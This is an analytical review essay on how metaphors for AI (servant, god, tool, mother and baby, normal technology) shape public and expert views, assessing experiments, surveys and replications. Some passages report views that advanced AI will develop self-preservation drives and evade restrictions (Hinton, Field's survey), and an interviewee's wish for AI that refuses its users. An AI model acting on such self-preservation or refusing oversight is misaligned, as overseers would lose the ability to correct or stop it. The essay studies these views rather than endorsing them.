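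Autonomy and sentience both raised moral consideration, but only autonomy consistently raised the perceived threat. Sentience raised it in the second experiment but not in the two larger ones, probably because the second experiment did not specify whether Corion was autonomous and participants made their own assumptions. They rated the sentient Corion's autonomy 37 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than that of the Corion without feelings. When participants were told whether Corion was autonomous, sentience had much less effect on those ratings and no detectable effect on fear. Pauketat and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that ChatGPT had changed the news about AI by the third experiment.

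The Corion that is sentient but not autonomous is the closest to a servant. It prompted more moral consideration than the Corion with neither quality, and in both experiments that included it, adding autonomy produced no detectable further increase. People can evidently care how others treat an AI without thinking of it as free. In the third experiment, they also saw AI as less harmful after reading about this Corion than after reading about one that was both sentient and autonomous. That difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.049), and the fourth experiment, with twice as many people, found no significant difference in perceived harm between any two versions.

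These results suggest that the servant metaphor could affect people in two ways. If "servant" makes people imagine an obedient creature with feelings, they should care more about AI without fearing it more. Both care and fear should rise if they imagine someone who might quit or fight back. There is little reason to expect either image to change policy views, because autonomy never significantly affected support for bans, and sentience raised support once, lowered it once and made no difference in the largest experiment.

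Pauketat and colleagues also combined all the outcomes and found that sentience had a larger average effect (*d* = 0.90) than autonomy (*d* = 0.70). These averages are much higher than anything in the table because they include ratings of Corion's mind, autonomy and sentience, which the texts described directly. The results were consistent without the ratings of autonomy and sentience, but the effects on judgments about rights and risk are still small to moderate.

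The experiments are a poor test of the word "servant". The version of Corion without autonomy can't act on its own goals, whereas a slave can but is forbidden to. Much of what makes slavery wrong lies in that difference, which no version of Corion captures. The story about overtime comes close, since it describes unfair treatment by a superior, but every group read it, so it can't explain any difference between the groups. "Slave" also recalls the history of human slavery, which might affect people whatever they believe about a machine's feelings.

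Participants also read seven statements and an example saying that Corion had feelings, which the word "servant" only suggests. In the second experiment, the description of Corion's feelings raised its perceived sentience by 63 points out of 100, but support for treating AI well rose by only about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. If calling an AI a servant raised its perceived sentience by 10 points, and moral consideration rose in proportion, the effect on moral consideration would be a *d* of about 0.04, and a study would need more than 20,000 people to detect it reliably. The word could have a larger effect only in some other way, such as by reminding people of what was done to human slaves.

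## AI as a god

Unlike a servant, a god gives orders or at least answers to nobody. When Cheng and colleagues asked Americans for a metaphor for AI, only about 1% chose a god, and those people trusted AI slightly more than others did. The comparison is more prominent in public debate, where people use it to support opposite policies.

In 2015 the Silicon Valley engineer Anthony Levandowski founded Way of the Future, a church for the worship of AI. Its mission, quoted in *Prompts and Prayers* (Cheres, Groza and colleagues, 2026), was to promote "the realization of a Godhead based on artificial intelligence". The small church did not last long. In April 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth used the same comparison as a warning, in a *Financial Times* essay called *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. He used the term to mean a superintelligent system that learns by itself and can transform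 the world, and suggested allowing work on it only inside a highly secure facility.

### Gods, prophets and idols

Most religious talk about AI is less serious than this. The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied people who describe themselves online as "blessed by the algorithm", for instance when a platform shows their posts to a large audience. Cheres and colleagues take the phrase as a sign that some people treat the output of algorithms as if it had divine authority. Some may, but others are probably joking, like people who thank the parking gods without believing in them.

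Cheres and colleagues also collected religious language about AI from six Reddit forums. A language model extracted 7,857 religious or spiritual statements from 2,051 posts and comments and grouped similar ones together. The themes included AI as a saviour that grants immortality, AI as the Antichrist, and the singularity (the moment when AI overtakes human intelligence) as the end of the world. One contributor feared a "Cyborg Theocracy", in which people would treat the decisions of algorithms as sacred.

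The researchers' method can't establish their conclusion that this religious framing arose naturally in the discussions, because they found the posts by searching for phrases such as "AI god", "worship AI" and "pray to AI", then instructed the model to look for religious points. They also searched for "I ask AI for life advice", which people can write without any religious meaning. The study is a useful catalogue of what people mean when they compare AI to something divine, but it doesn't show how many people do so.

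Comparisons between AI and religious figures have different implications. Some forum users claim that God or Satan speaks through ChatGPT, which casts the chatbot as a prophet or a medium. A prophet's authority comes only from the god who sends the message, so the sensible response is to ask where the message comes from. Comparing AI to the Antichrist implies that it has great power and bad intentions, which is a reason to resist it.

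Religious leaders tend to warn about a different danger. Zheng, Law and colleagues report in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* that the Vatican cautioned in 2025 against replacing God with artefacts, and that Pope Leo XIV warned in 2026 against relying on AI as an oracle. In the biblical tradition, an idol is a human-made object that people worship, and it has none of the powers they credit it with. If AI is an idol, the danger is that people will trust something that doesn't deserve it, whereas Hogarth's "God-like AI" would be dangerous because it would be as powerful as the name suggests.

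Calling an AI system an idol also draws attention to its manufacturer, which the deity metaphor leaves out. Someone who hears the city's ambulance system called an idol has a reason to ask who made it and who profits when the dispatchers stop questioning it.

### God in the description, in mind or in a person's beliefs

Research on religion and AI covers three separate influences on how people judge AI, though researchers often cite one another's work as if it all concerned the same thing. Suppose a resident has to decide whether to trust an AI ambulance system. A newspaper may have called the system a god. The resident may be thinking about God after coming from church, even if the newspaper called the system software. Or the resident may be religious, regardless of what the newspaper said or whether they had just been to church.

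A newspaper's description of AI as a god is a metaphor for AI, unlike religious belief or a task that makes people think about God. Researchers can randomly assign people to read the description or do the task. They can't assign religious belief, so studies of believers can find only correlations.

The best-known experiments in this area made people think about God before they judged AI.

### Advice after thinking about God

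*Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) reported eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 people. When participants had God in mind, they were more willing to consider AI recommendations and relied less on human ones. The decisions concerned entertainment, food, mutual funds and dental procedures. Fuqua School of Business' *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI* also lists the choice of a romantic partner.

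The proposed explanation is that thinking about God makes people feel small, which leads them to recognise that humans make mistakes. They would then rely less on human advisers and find AI more attractive by comparison.

The paper also includes data on 53,563 people in 21 countries and their use of robo-advisors, which are automated investment services. Karataş and Cutright say these data corroborate the experiments, but nobody assigned these people to think about God, so this too is only a correlation.

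A year later, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) repeated the five experiments that had been run online. They followed the original procedures closely and found weaker results in every case, as reported in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?* FORRT's online atlas of replications records the outcome as a failure in its entry *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*. The entry gives the correlation *r* between thinking about God and relying on AI as 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 in the repeats of Studies 1, 2a, 2b and 3. The result for Study 5 was also not statistically different from zero.

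An *r* of 0.03 is tiny. If half of all people chose an AI's advice over a human's, an effect of this size would mean that about 51.5% of those who thought about God chose the AI, compared with 48.5% of the others. The gap in the ambulance example was five times as large.

The size of effect that the replications can rule out depends on how many people took part in each. The original experiments averaged about 308 participants. With a sample of that size, the margin of error for *r* is about 0.11, so a result of 0.02 would be compatible with a true effect of up to about 0.13. Pooling five such experiments would reduce the margin to about 0.05, so consistent results near zero are more informative together than any one of them alone.

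*Does Religious Priming Induce Greater Prejudice?* (Snell, Zuckerman and Le, 2022) combined 44 experiments in which researchers reminded a total of 11,330 people of religion and then measured their negativity towards other groups. The average effect was *r* = 0.06. If reminders of God affect trust in AI about as much, an experiment would need around 2,200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, almost as many as took part in all eight original experiments. An experiment with 308 people would have less than a one in five chance.

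Another finding of this kind has failed to replicate. In 2015, Kupor, Laurin and Levav published nine studies suggesting that reminders of God make people take more risks, and all nine were statistically significant. *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* reports two preregistered replications with 1,104 people and no sign of the effect. Nine significant results in a row are less reassuring than they seem, because even if the effect were real and each study had an 80% chance of detecting it, all nine would succeed only about 13% of the time. This is a good reason to give large replications more weight than a long series of small successful studies, though it isn't evidence of a fault in the experiments on AI.

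### Careless participants and changed attitudes

Karataş and Cutright (2024), in *Reply to Moore et al*, point to two possible moderators (conditions that strengthen or weaken an effect): whether participants properly carried out the task meant to make them think about God, and what they thought of AI beforehand.

Studies of this kind often use a short writing exercise. In *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds*, for example, online participants wrote five to eight sentences about why someone might or might not believe in God before they judged a robot. It's reasonable to worry that participants who want to finish quickly can type a few stock phrases without thinking about the topic. If only half the participants engage with the task, and it has no effect on the rest, the measured effect will be about half its true size.

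But inattention would have to be extremely common to explain these results. The four published correlations average 0.02. If the true effect were 0.15 among people who did the task, only about 13% of participants could have done it. Chance may have lowered the correlations a little, so the true share may be higher, but most participants would still have had to ignore the instructions. Moore and colleagues also used the original procedures, so carelessness explains the different results only if the new participants were much more careless than the original ones.

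Analysing only the diligent participants would create another problem, because people who write thoughtfully about God are probably more religious, or more conscientious, than people who don't. If researchers remove careless writers from only the God group, random assignment no longer makes the two groups comparable. They would need to apply an equally demanding test to the comparison group, and even then the two tasks might discourage different kinds of people.

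Prior attitudes are a more plausible explanation. The replications followed a paper from August 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous. People who already like taking advice from AI have less reason to become more willing to take it, and people who have firmly rejected it may not change their minds. A similar problem may have affected the climate experiments in which almost everyone was already worried.

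Under this explanation, the effect is real but narrower than the original paper reported. That paper found it for a wide variety of decisions, but if it now depends on attitudes that have changed since then, it may no longer apply to many people. A new experiment could test this by measuring attitudes to AI first, stating in advance which participants should respond to thoughts of God, and recruiting enough of them. Until someone runs that experiment, both moderators are hypotheses about why the replications failed.

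Moore and colleagues note that they did not repeat the three other experiments and can't say why the published effects may not have replicated. They conclude that the evidence is "less compelling than the original paper purported". Thinking about God probably has little or no effect on whether people in online studies accept advice from AI. The other three experiments could still hold up, but they probably shouldn't be relied on, given that all five replications failed.

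### Why the dispute isn't about the metaphor

The experiments prompted participants to think about God but did not change how AI was described. Even if every replication had succeeded, they would not have shown that calling AI a god makes people trust it.

The proposed explanation doesn't require any resemblance between AI and God. If people feel small and remember that humans make mistakes, they should become more open to any non-human source of advice, including a printed table of mutual fund returns. Under the deity metaphor, by contrast, people would apply what they know about gods to AI. They might conclude that it sees everything or that nobody may question it.

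In Study 5 of their eight experiments, Karataş and Cutright examined whether people accept advice from AI because AI and God both seem mysterious, and found no support for this. This is slight evidence that the metaphor played no role in these experiments. But mystery is only one trait a god might share with AI, and participants who heard AI called a god might have thought of power or knowledge instead.

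Thinking about God and hearing AI described as a god could have opposite effects. A believer who has just been thinking about God may be more offended than usual when a company describes its product as all-knowing. Researchers could test this by giving half the participants a task about God and half a task about their day, then describing the ambulance system as a god to half of each group and as software to the rest. The original experiments had equivalents of only the two groups that read about software, so they did not test the metaphor.

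The outcomes were also limited to advice on personal choices. Participants who let an AI recommend a film or a dental procedure give up only a little control, since they can ignore the recommendation. Their willingness to do so provides almost no evidence about whether they think governments should restrain AI.

### Reading about AI and feeling closer to God

Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) examined influence in the opposite direction, from AI to religion, in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*. They argue that people have traditionally turned to gods for help with problems that humans can't solve, such as predicting the weather or curing an illness. If AI seems able to solve those problems, people may have less use for religion.

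Study 5 was a preregistered experiment with 1,400 recruits, 1,371 of whom were included in the analysis. About half read three paragraphs about AI, on ChatGPT, AI-generated X-rays and connected devices in farming. The others read about scientific findings in the same fields: a brain area involved in sign language, a link between vitamin D and skin cancer, and photosynthesis. After each paragraph, participants rated from 1 to 7 whether reading it strengthened their religious conviction and made them feel closer to God.

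Average agreement was 0.71 points lower in the AI group (95% CI 0.51 to 0.91). This effect (*d* of roughly 0.4) is much larger than most effects of metaphors. The difference was 1.05 points among participants who identified as religious and 0.19 points among the others, where it was not quite statistically significant.

Jackson and colleagues conclude that learning about AI reduces religious conviction more than learning about science does, but their questions don't quite measure this. Someone can disagree that a paragraph about ChatGPT strengthened their faith without thinking that it weakened it. The study also had no group that read a neutral text or nothing, so the difference could come entirely from the science texts. Many believers see God's work in nature, so a paragraph about photosynthesis may well make them feel closer to God, while one about farm sensors leaves their faith unchanged.

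The same objection applies to the researchers' explanation. Participants associated AI less with the laws of nature than they did the scientific findings, and this statistically accounted for the whole difference in religious conviction. The researchers take this to mean that people see AI, like God, as operating outside those laws. However, the science texts were about plants, skin and brains, and the AI texts were about machines, so participants may have been reporting which texts were about nature.

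Jackson and colleagues deliberately avoided the deity metaphor in their experiment, because prompting participants to think of AI as god-like could have interfered with their answers about religion. This was sensible for their research question, but it means the experiment provides no evidence about the metaphor's effects.

The god comparison can also apply to the people who use AI. In a supplementary study, 76 business executives were more inclined after a day-long seminar on AI to believe that automation gives people "superhuman" abilities and lets them break the laws of nature. Here the users are the gods and AI is their instrument, which is close to the tool metaphor and places responsibility with the users. Likewise, a journalist who writes that a company is "playing God" is criticising the company.

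The rest of the paper tracks religious belief over time. Countries with many industrial robots became about 3% less religious per decade from 2006 to 2019, while countries with few hardly changed. In a New Zealand survey from 2009 to 2020, people whose jobs involved more AI were less likely to believe in God, and individuals became slightly less likely to believe as their exposure increased. The researchers adjusted for wealth and for other kinds of technology or scientific work, depending on the study. But they estimated exposure to AI in New Zealand from how important programming was in each occupation, and few programmers worked with AI in 2009, so the New Zealand pattern may have more to do with programmers than with AI.

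### Believers who consult AI and believers who fear it

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about what religious people think of AI. Zheng and colleagues found that religious people ask AI for moral advice more often, but *God or the Machine?* links religiosity to negative attitudes toward it.

Zheng and colleagues surveyed 348 Americans in March 2025 and another 347 in September, all through Prolific. The main question was how often participants sought moral advice from a chatbot, from never (1) to at least once a day (7). The answers correlated with how religious people said they were (*r* = 0.21 in the first survey and 0.27 in the second), and more strongly with how often they prayed and attended services (0.31 and 0.33). Most of the relationship remained after adjusting for age, education, income, social status and politics.

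Most of these people were probably not treating the chatbot as a god. People who prayed often also sought more advice from 13 kinds of non-religious sources, human and otherwise. The researchers used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a relationship operates through a third variable. This general habit of seeking moral advice accounted for the largest share, about 72% of the relationship in the first survey and 45% in the second. Believing that chatbots are trusted authorities on moral questions accounted for a little over 20% in each. The tendency to see chatbots as human-like made no clear contribution once the researchers included the other variables.

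Part of the relationship may also come from how people fill in questionnaires. Participants used the same scale to rate how often they prayed, attended services, asked people for advice and asked chatbots for advice. Some people tend to choose high numbers and others low ones, which makes all such answers correlate. The researchers also did not adjust for how much people use chatbots for other purposes.

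A lack of other people to ask does not seem to explain why religious people turn to chatbots. In the second survey, the relationship was stronger among people with better access to other, non-religious sources of advice.

*God or the Machine?* covers a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans and a separate sample of 411 religious Americans. Chileans who were more religious were more anxious about AI, and Americans in the sample who were more religious saw AI as more of a threat. The paper suggests that social identity and moral objections to interfering with nature may help explain this. The American study also measured aversion to "playing God" and the belief that God created humans in his own image. Someone who holds that belief may object to a machine that imitates humans without thinking the machine is anything like a god.

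Much of the conflict arises because the studies measured different outcomes. Asking for advice is a behavior, while anxiety and perceived threat are attitudes, so the same person may ask a chatbot whether to forgive a sister and still worry about what AI will do to society. If religious people seek more advice from every source, they will also consult chatbots more, even if they like chatbots no better than other people do.

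This doesn't explain everything. In the first survey by Zheng and colleagues, more religious participants also thought chatbots were better at giving moral advice and trusted their authority more, both of which are attitudes. In the second, the link with authority was no longer significant after demographic adjustments. *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students*, which covers Poland and the United Kingdom, also reports that more religious people trusted AI more. By contrast, supplementary studies by Jackson and colleagues found that religious people in the United States and around the world viewed automation less favourably, even after adjusting for their views on science.

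Differences between the samples probably explain some of the remaining disagreement. Roughly a quarter to a third of the participants in Zheng's surveys were atheists or agnostics, so the results partly compare believers with non-believers. The American sample in *God or the Machine?* included only religious people, so it compares more religious people with less religious ones. Prolific users have also had more experience with AI than other Americans, and this may be especially true of religious users. Surveying one sample of the general population about advice, trust and threat would be more informative than comparing these papers further.

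None of this research measures the deity metaphor either. Zheng and colleagues suggest that chatbots may appeal to believers partly because they resemble deities, in that they seem to know almost everything, are always available and have no body. The researchers did not ask participants whether they saw this resemblance. A believer who did see it might consult the chatbot more, or might stop using it and talk to a priest instead.

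### What an experiment on the metaphor would need

None of the experiments on religion described here randomly assigned people to hear AI called a god and then asked whether they supported regulating it, halting its development or obeying it. There is therefore no good basis for saying that Hogarth's phrase makes people want restraint or that Levandowski's makes them want to submit.

*Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* indirectly addresses part of the question. Participants read either that AI will probably become far more intelligent than any human or that it will never match human intelligence, then rated how moral, trustworthy and safe they expected it to be. This design can test whether people assume that a very capable being will also be good, the assumption behind deferring to a god. But the texts make literal predictions about AI's abilities, and readers who change their minds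 may simply have believed the experts mentioned in the text.

To test the metaphor, researchers could tell all participants that an AI ambulance dispatch system outperforms every human dispatcher, but tell only some of them that it watches over the city like a god. Within that group, some could read about a caring god and others about an indifferent one, so that opposite reactions don't cancel out.

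The questions should then offer participants real choices, such as whether crews should follow instructions from the system that they disagree with, whether dispatchers should be able to overrule it, and whether the city should stop using it until outside experts have examined it. Saying yes to the first would indicate obedience, and saying yes to the others would indicate a wish for restraint. A separate question could cover whether shutting the system down would wrong it, because research on religion and AI has barely examined what people owe a machine they regard as divine.

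Researchers should compare believers with non-believers, because "god" means something different to someone who prays than to someone who associates the word with video games. They should ask about religion some days before the experiment or at the end of it. A question about faith just before the text would make everyone think about God, which would mix the two influences the experiment was meant to separate.

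An experiment on the single word "god" could need almost 20,000 participants, judging by the political studies. A text that develops the comparison between AI and a god throughout might have an effect closer to the average for metaphorical concepts (*d* = 0.22), which about 650 participants would be enough to detect. Testing whether believers and non-believers respond differently would take several times as many.

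## Metaphors among AI experts and policymakers

People who work on AI might be harder to sway with metaphors than the public, because they have other ways of thinking about it. The experiment on Dr. A.I. fits this idea, since only students with little experience of AI blamed the system more when it was called an agent. But experts also coin many of the metaphors that journalists and politicians repeat, and they disagree about what AI resembles.

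### Tools, coworkers and digital minds

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, studied how AI professionals make sense of their field. They recruited 44 people through AI events on LinkedIn, mostly managers, data scientists, researchers and engineers. They held 30 interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023, with 13 people taking part in both years.

They also used a program to find groups of related words in 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million posts by verified Twitter accounts, all from 2018 to 2024. Typical groups were about job replacement, killer robots and bias. The interviewers used early versions of these groups as prompts, asking participants what they thought of each topic.

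One of the three main debates was about "mind". Positions ranged from AI as a passive tool to AI as a humanlike coworker or companion, which the researchers call a digital mind. One participant, Sergio, dismissed talk of AI coworkers as "more a marketing ploy" and said that to him AI was still a tool. Another, Raymond, thought a chatbot deserved the status of an "early proto-entity".

Other researchers have proposed finer distinctions, such as a scheme with four roles: tool, servant, assistant and mediator. Anthis and colleagues suspect that public debate merges the last three into one. This would fit the survey of Americans' own metaphors, where servants did not form a separate group. Raymond did bring up slavery, but only to mock the view, defended earlier by Bryson, that AI should be a slave. He thought enslaving something smarter and more powerful than its owners would end badly.

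Participants used both ends of the debate to decide who is responsible for what AI does:

- Edward called AI a "collection of methods" with no moral component. A government can use it to track dissidents and a biologist to count whales, so responsibility lies with whoever applies it.
- Paul had sat on the AI ethics committee of a large international organisation. He argued that AI can't be "an agent of evil" when it does as it is told, and blamed the person who gives the order. By his account, other members were frustrated that they couldn't make AI a moral agent, and the committee broke up without agreeing on any standard.
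- Raymond feared that an obedient tool would let a malicious person do enormous damage. He wanted an AI smart enough to refuse, which would make the machine's independence a safeguard against its users.

The tool metaphor implies that some human is responsible, but doesn't specify which one. Edward blamed the user, while Manish, a developer, told his peers not to blame the data for their own decisions. Simon, who sells AI customer service tools, said in 2021 that nobody is fully accountable for systems that people build as "bits on bits on bits on bits". Two years later he said that a computer is only as biased as the data people put into it.

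These interviews are good evidence that professionals use such descriptions when they argue about responsibility. They can't show that the descriptions change anyone's mind, and the paper says its method doesn't support strong causal claims. The participants were also unusually active in AI networking, and one researcher coded all the interviews.

### A controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent

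*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed AI experts on similar views. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. Participants rated their familiarity with eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety, and their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows the statements closest to judgments of control, rights and risk, with the share of all participants who agreed and the average rating in each profession.

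| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
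| Some AIs, now or in future, may have welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |

Answers to the first three statements tended to correlate. Field calls this the view of AI as a "controllable tool". People who held it were more likely to want companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon. The survey defined AGI as AI that does science better than the best human scientists. People with the opposing view, of AI as an "uncontrollable agent", expected AI to have self-preservation drives and were concerned about catastrophe. This view was more common among safety researchers.

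Support for the two views also varied with knowledge of AI safety concepts. Among participants who knew at least a fair amount about scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. The gap was smaller for instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals will all seek things like self-preservation. Of those who knew the idea, 29% expected future AIs to be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others.

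Most of the experts knew little about these ideas. For instrumental convergence, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or better.)

The evidence that experts divide into two camps is weaker. Field looked for correlations between answers and did not report how many people held each view. Field set the threshold for including a link at a correlation of 0.25, at which one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The average rating for "tools without their own goals" was 3.06, almost exactly neutral. Many experts may therefore hold a position between the two views, or parts of both.

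The comparison with safety researchers rests on very few people. Their published averages are all consistent with a group of seven, most of whom Field recruited from an AI safety fellowship. Their average was too low for any of the seven to have agreed that we can always turn AI off. If all seven knew about scalable oversight, leaving them out would raise the 15% figure to a little over 20%, but the new figure would be based on fewer than 20 people.

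Answers to the question about AI welfare, by contrast, had little connection with the other beliefs, so seeing AI as a tool does little to predict whether an expert thinks some AI might one day deserve moral consideration. The phrase "now or in the future" makes this easier to understand, since someone can regard today's systems as tools and still think a very different machine might deserve such consideration later.

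### Whether the metaphor or the belief comes first

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on scenarios for AI catastrophe, cites Field's survey as showing that experts disagree about the risk partly because they have had different exposure to safety arguments. Field also suggests that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. This explanation could be right, but the survey can't establish it.

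Experts who are already worried have a good reason to read about AI safety and learn its vocabulary, while those who think the danger is far-fetched will probably spend the time on something else. The correlation between concern and familiarity with safety research therefore doesn't show that scepticism comes from ignorance of that research. The same survey found that the most concerned participants knew slightly less about machine learning, so the same reasoning would imply that worry comes from ignorance of engineering.

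Here too, it is unclear whether the metaphor shapes people's views or follows from them. People who have concluded, for technical reasons, that AI systems won't develop goals may use "tool" as a short name for that conclusion. The survey's wording makes this likely. Its statement defines a "tool" as having no goals or drives of its own, so agreeing with it is closer to making a literal prediction than to choosing a metaphor.

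Field's survey included an experiment in which each participant read one of four texts, assigned at random, and then rated the nine statements again. Three of the texts were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a magazine article about blocking malicious uses of AI, was the comparison text. Concern rose slightly after reading, but Field found no significant effect of any text.

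Field takes this as a sign that experts have firm world views, but it would take a much larger experiment to show that. Only 87 participants got past the reading task, about 22 per text. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about *d* = 0.85, several times larger than almost any effect of metaphor in the studies of the public. The texts also differed in their arguments, authors and tone, so even a clear result would not have isolated the effect of a metaphor.

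### How experts respond to the wording of a question

There is much better evidence that experts' answers depend on how a question is framed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had recently published at leading AI venues. Some predicted when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, while others predicted the same for every *occupation*.

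These seem to be nearly the same event, because an occupation consists of tasks. The researchers turned each person's answers into a curve of probability over time and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and 69 years later, in 2116, for occupations. Earlier rounds in 2016 and 2022 also produced gaps of more than 60 years.

The difference between "task" and "occupation" may not explain the whole gap. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, participants had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of difficulties that are easy to overlook when considering "every task".

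Some participants may also have predicted when employers would replace people, although both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, makes this mistake when it describes the question about occupations as requiring economic deployment.

Another comparison in the survey avoids these problems because it asked about the same event in two ways. Half the participants gave the number of years until the event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being possible. The other half gave the chance that it would be possible within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For machines that outperform people at every task, the estimated 50% point was 17 years away with the first format and 34 years away with the second. Judgments of risk also varied with the question,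 with between 38% and 51% of participants giving at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

So AI experts are also affected by how a question is worded. However, none of these questions used a metaphor, and answering them required numbers that nobody knows how to calculate. An expert who has never estimated when full automation will arrive has to come up with a date on the spot, and may rely on whatever is in the question. The same expert might already have a firm opinion about whether AI is a tool, which would be harder to change.

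The forecast dates are now outdated. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it, though they did better than the public. In an April and May 2026 survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction.

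These years can't be compared directly with 2047 or 2116, because the new question covered only work that is mainly non-physical. It also required AI to outperform a professional in the top tenth on 90% of tasks, and asked what the panel would agree on. Someone who expects AI to do office work very well and plumbing badly would give very different answers to the two surveys without contradicting themselves.

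### Analogies in policy and in court

In *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors and Why They Matter for Policy* (2023), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies from debates among experts, policymakers and the public. Maas argues that an analogy can influence policy at five points: what engineers build, which effects researchers study, which problems reach the political agenda, which solutions policymakers consider, and how legislatures and courts apply the law.

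Maas draws on legal scholarship and historical cases, such as lawyers' and politicians' metaphors for the early internet. These cases show that people in power reason with analogies in public. They don't show whether a different analogy would have led to a different law, since a politician may pick a comparison to suit a policy already decided on. Maas's main advice, to examine analogies carefully before relying on them, is sensible either way.

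Comparing AI to nuclear technology has led to a proposal for control. In June 2023 the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he was favourable to an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The reasoning is that nuclear technology is useful but can cause a catastrophe, that inspectors make it safer by tracking dangerous material, and that AI needs inspectors too.

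The comparison fails at the second step because enriched uranium is scarce and hard to make, whereas anyone with a copy of an AI model can make another for almost nothing. Supporters of inspection reply that training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors could count. That is a reasonable argument for an agency, but it depends on facts about chips rather than on the comparison with uranium, and it weakens if developers learn to get the same abilities out of fewer chips.

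Courts also face competing analogies. In January 2023 a group of artists sued Stability AI and two other companies over AI image generators, calling Stability AI's system a "21st-century collage tool". This analogy implies that the company is cutting up other people's pictures and should need their permission. Defenders of such systems often compare them to art students, who may study any painting without asking the painter.

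An image generator isn't much like a collage-maker or an art student. It doesn't normally paste together pieces of stored pictures, although it can sometimes reproduce one almost exactly, and unlike a student, it can turn out millions of images for a company. A judge could set both comparisons aside and ask what the company copied, for what purpose, and how the copying affected the artists' income.

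### A mother and her baby

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton compared AI to a mother and people to her baby. He expects AI systems to become much smarter than people and to seek survival and more control. He thinks companies that plan to keep such systems submissive will fail, because the systems will find ways around any restriction. The only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was "a mother being controlled by her baby". He therefore proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would care about people even when it no longer had to obey them.

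Hinton's metaphor reverses the servant metaphor, since the machine is in charge and people depend on its affection. It is closer to a benevolent version of "God-like AI", but Hinton does not assume that a powerful being will be good by nature. He asks researchers to make it good.

The weakest part of the mother-and-baby comparison is the word "controlled". A crying baby can get its mother out of bed, but it doesn't decide where the family lives or whether it gets vaccinated. People in the baby's position might be safe and well cared for but have no say in anything important, which is not what most people mean when they tell pollsters that AI should stay under human control. Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, rejected the comparison and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

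The comparison also doesn't explain how to build a maternal instinct into AI, and Hinton acknowledged that he didn't know how. Maternal care evolved over millions of years because offspring carry their parents' genes, and some mothers still neglect their children. AI developers have no equivalent process. People who find the image comforting may overlook that the proposal is an unsolved research problem.

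Earlier that year Hinton had compared AI to a cute tiger cub that might want to kill its owner once it grew up. In that comparison people are the owners and can still get rid of the animal, while in the later one they are the infants. His worry about AI was much the same both times, which suggests that, at least for him, the belief came first and he used the metaphors to try to explain it.

### Electricity and the internet

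*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of" and argues that keeping control doesn't require drastic policies. Its examples of normal technologies include electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

Narayanan and Kapoor start by distinguishing the invention of a technology from its use. Steam-powered factories drove all their machines from large shafts, and when electric motors arrived, managers needed time to realise that they could give each machine its own motor and rearrange the floor. Anthis and colleagues also discuss this history. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. They therefore recommend making society more resilient to accidents and misuse,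 and relying on familiar safeguards such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organisations because that would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

Managers of an ambulance service could follow this advice by testing the dispatch system on a few routes, keeping a human able to overrule it, and expanding its role as they learn how it fails.

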